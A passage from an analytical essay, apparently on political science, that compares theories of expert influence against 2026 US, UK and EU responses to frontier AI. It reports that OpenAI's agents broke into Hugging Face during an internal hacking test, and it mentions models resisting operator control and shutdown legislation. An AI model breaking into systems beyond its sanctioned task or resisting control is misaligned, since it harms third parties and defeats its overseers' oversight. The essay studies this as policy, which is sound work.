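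| Cohesion and status | Status stays high; cohesion is uncertain | Turing Award winners took opposite sides |

He concluded that the window of influence might be shrinking but was unlikely to close, and that the subject might become more politicised. The subject did become more politicised, at least in Washington. His remark about jumps in capability was even more prescient, since he gave language models as an example. But he was wrong about the timing, because the window was about to open wider than ever.

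The forecast is a weak test of the theory for two reasons. Belfield's AI community was much broader than the catastrophic-risk experts, since it included employees protesting against military contracts and campaigners against autonomous weapons. And "shrinking but unlikely to close" fits almost any outcome except total exclusion. Cross's conditions are not weighted, so they don't predict anything definite when three improve and two get worse.

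Belfield noted that campaigners against autonomous weapons had no figures on the humanitarian harm, and would have none until armies used the weapons. Experts on loss of control had the same problem in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 they could cite incidents.

### Three rival accounts

In a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists keep refining, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who is in office. A policy window opens, usually briefly, when a new problem or a political change lets someone attach a ready proposal to a problem. In Haas's theory, experts explain the problem to puzzled leaders, whereas in Kingdon's, specialists already have a solution and wait for a problem it can be attached to. Dates can help distinguish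 the two theories, since a proposal drafted before the shock fits Kingdon's better.

The second rival account, the political one that Haas himself described, is that leaders use experts to pursue goals they already had. The third, business power, is that companies decide how far any policy goes, whatever the experts advise. A second shock in 2026 provided new evidence for comparing all four accounts.

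| Account | Expected after a second shock | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas's theory | Alarmed leaders seek out recognised experts and adopt their view of the problem | Leaders are alarmed but turn only to people they already listened to, or consult experts and adopt nothing |
| Policy windows | Ready proposals pass when a problem and politics coincide | Major new policy in an unfavourable political moment |
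| Existing ends | Leaders take the advice that suits earlier aims | Leaders take advice that damages those aims |
| Business power | Companies block or dilute costly measures | Costly duties pass against united company opposition |

### Mythos and the June order

In February 2026 the Trump administration was still fighting laws on frontier AI, even those written by Republicans. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes a 12 February letter in which the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it later died in the state Senate.

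In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. This was much better evidence than the experts had in 2023, because a security official can check whether a flaw is real. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes officials as spooked and attributes the White House's change of course to their alarm.

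The change was fast. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and Tom's Hardware relays reports that an early draft would have required testing before release. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials publicly compared the plan to the agency that approves medicines. The same president had revoked Biden's order, so a change of government can't explain this. Another change since February, though, was the March departure of David Sacks, the administration's leading critic of AI regulation.

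The White House turned mainly to companies and security officials. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the major AI companies worked on the order directly with the White House, including Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. The Treasury consulted banks, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. Any role independent safety researchers had was not public.

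Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relays reports that Sacks had called him that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation. The *Washington Post* also reported calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but Musk denied it and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Sacks accepted that the worries about Mythos were legitimate, but said on his podcast that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using the model to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". This is a hostile description of Haas's fourth step, which Sacks evidently thought was working.

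Lennett reports that Sacks called the order just something "doomers" wanted, while The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* attributes the remark to an unnamed official who spoke to Axios. Whoever said it, opponents of government testing still associated the idea with the catastrophic-risk experts, even when companies and security officials were the ones working on it.

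Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Commerce takes part through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted its operators' control, would be covered only if it was also very good at hacking.

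The administration had therefore adopted the experts' method of testing for a dangerous ability before release and acting above a threshold, but applied it only to the one danger its security agencies already understood. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, criticised the order as a "significant win for the military-industrial complex", which did gain from it.

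Business power explains some of the details. Some companies had wanted the draft's 90-day review cut to 14 days, and the final order cut it to 30. But the companies were divided. On the day Trump signed, OpenAI published a paper calling for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder suspects a mixture of real concern and self-interest, since large companies can afford compulsory tests and smaller rivals may not be able to. There is also little risk in asking for a law that the president won't sign. Even so, anyone who claims that "the companies" got what they wanted needs to specify which companies.

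### The break-in at Hugging Face

Mythos showed what a model could do when its makers used it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. The break-in was closer to what the catastrophic-risk experts had warned about than Mythos was. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

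Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, contained a similar shutdown requirement.

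The bill might not have applied to the break-in. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside "structured testing", but OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the trouble began in a test. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so its sponsors had probably drafted much of it earlier for a different danger. Kingdon would expect this when a window opens, but a ready-made solution may not fit the problem that draws attention to it.

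Senators responded to a researcher's resignation more than to a report. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people close to talks among Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, who said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for the senators' bipartisan safety bill. Belfield had foreseen something like this in the other half of his paper, which treats AI researchers as workers whose scarcity gives them bargaining power and who can protest by leaving. A resignation carries little technical information, but a senator can see that the person gave something up. Hinton's departure from Google had drawn attention in a similar way.

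In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was "essentially shut". By then Trump had dismissed the push for rules and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

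### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded by making an agreement with the companies. On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says that the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks, and that it seems to have no legal force. Safety researchers had proposed outside review and risk assessment for years, but the accord left the companies to carry them out.

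Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the government's personnel director. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. The article also says that Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were still advising the president.

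The force is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list does not include scientists as a group, though an AI safety organisation could be included as a public interest group. Clayton offered as a model the finance industry, where regulators and firms had worked out together how to measure risk. Under that model, AI companies would employ many of the experts.

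He also seemed fairly settled in his views. He had rejected a pause in development and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A leader who believes this is not uncertain in Haas's sense. Yet the force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*), so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its recommendations could still show that someone persuaded him to change his mind.

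The Justice Department also set up a task force to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Its members come from the FBI and the department's legal divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* adds that the task force will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors are the right people to pursue a hacker who uses AI, but they have less to offer when an AI agent breaks into a company without anyone telling it to.

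### Whom governments called on in 2026

| Response | Main advisers or participants | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| US order, June | AI companies, banks, security officials | Voluntary access to models, for cyber risks only |
| White House accord, September | Heads of six technology companies | Voluntary reviews and checks |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Intelligence chief and three other officials | Report due in early 2027 |
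| US–China dialogue, September | The two governments | Agreement to talk |
| Britain, October to November | AISI and company heads | More money, a cabinet committee, powers still before Parliament |
| EU, August to November | AI Office, advised by its Scientific Panel | Demands for information, no penalties |

Events in Washington came close to counting against Haas's theory. Officials were clearly alarmed, but they turned to companies and security agencies, which they had listened to all along. The evidence is less clear if the heads of some companies count as catastrophic-risk experts. Amodei had been a safety researcher, and Anthropic both raised the alarm about Mythos and advised on the response. But Anthropic also sells AI, so its access is poor evidence that the White House was deferring to disinterested experts.

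London and Brussels also turned to people they already listened to. In both places these included the catastrophic-risk experts, because AISI and the Scientific Panel had given them official roles. The 2026 trial weakens the theory's second step and strengthens its fourth. A frightened government consults the people it already knows, so experts gain most from a crisis if they gained official roles during an earlier one. The main exception is Britain in 2023, when Sunak, who had very few insiders who knew the subject, brought in outsiders.

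The account based on existing goals also fits the events well. Trump wanted to beat China and protect American networks, and the June order served both aims. He delayed the order when advisers told him it might hurt the effort to beat China. But the account doesn't explain why an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone wrote the order. The evidence from Mythos seems necessary to explain that.

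### The new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the elections of 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) attributes the issue's prominence to jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters had created an opportunity to change AI policy, mostly for reasons other than the experts' own.

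Members of Congress already had proposals. Members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its plan for responding to incidents relies on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, takes its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require audits when AI systems help build new models. Even Cruz, who had attacked Biden's order in 2024, now hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

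An appendix to Belfield's paper covers veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to any change. Trump is one, and he had ruled out federal regulation of AI. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House, where Democrats had won at least 259 seats, and 67 in the Senate, where they had won 56. A bill's supporters would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, unless the president changed his mind again. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the old Congress ended, but in late November it was still in committee.
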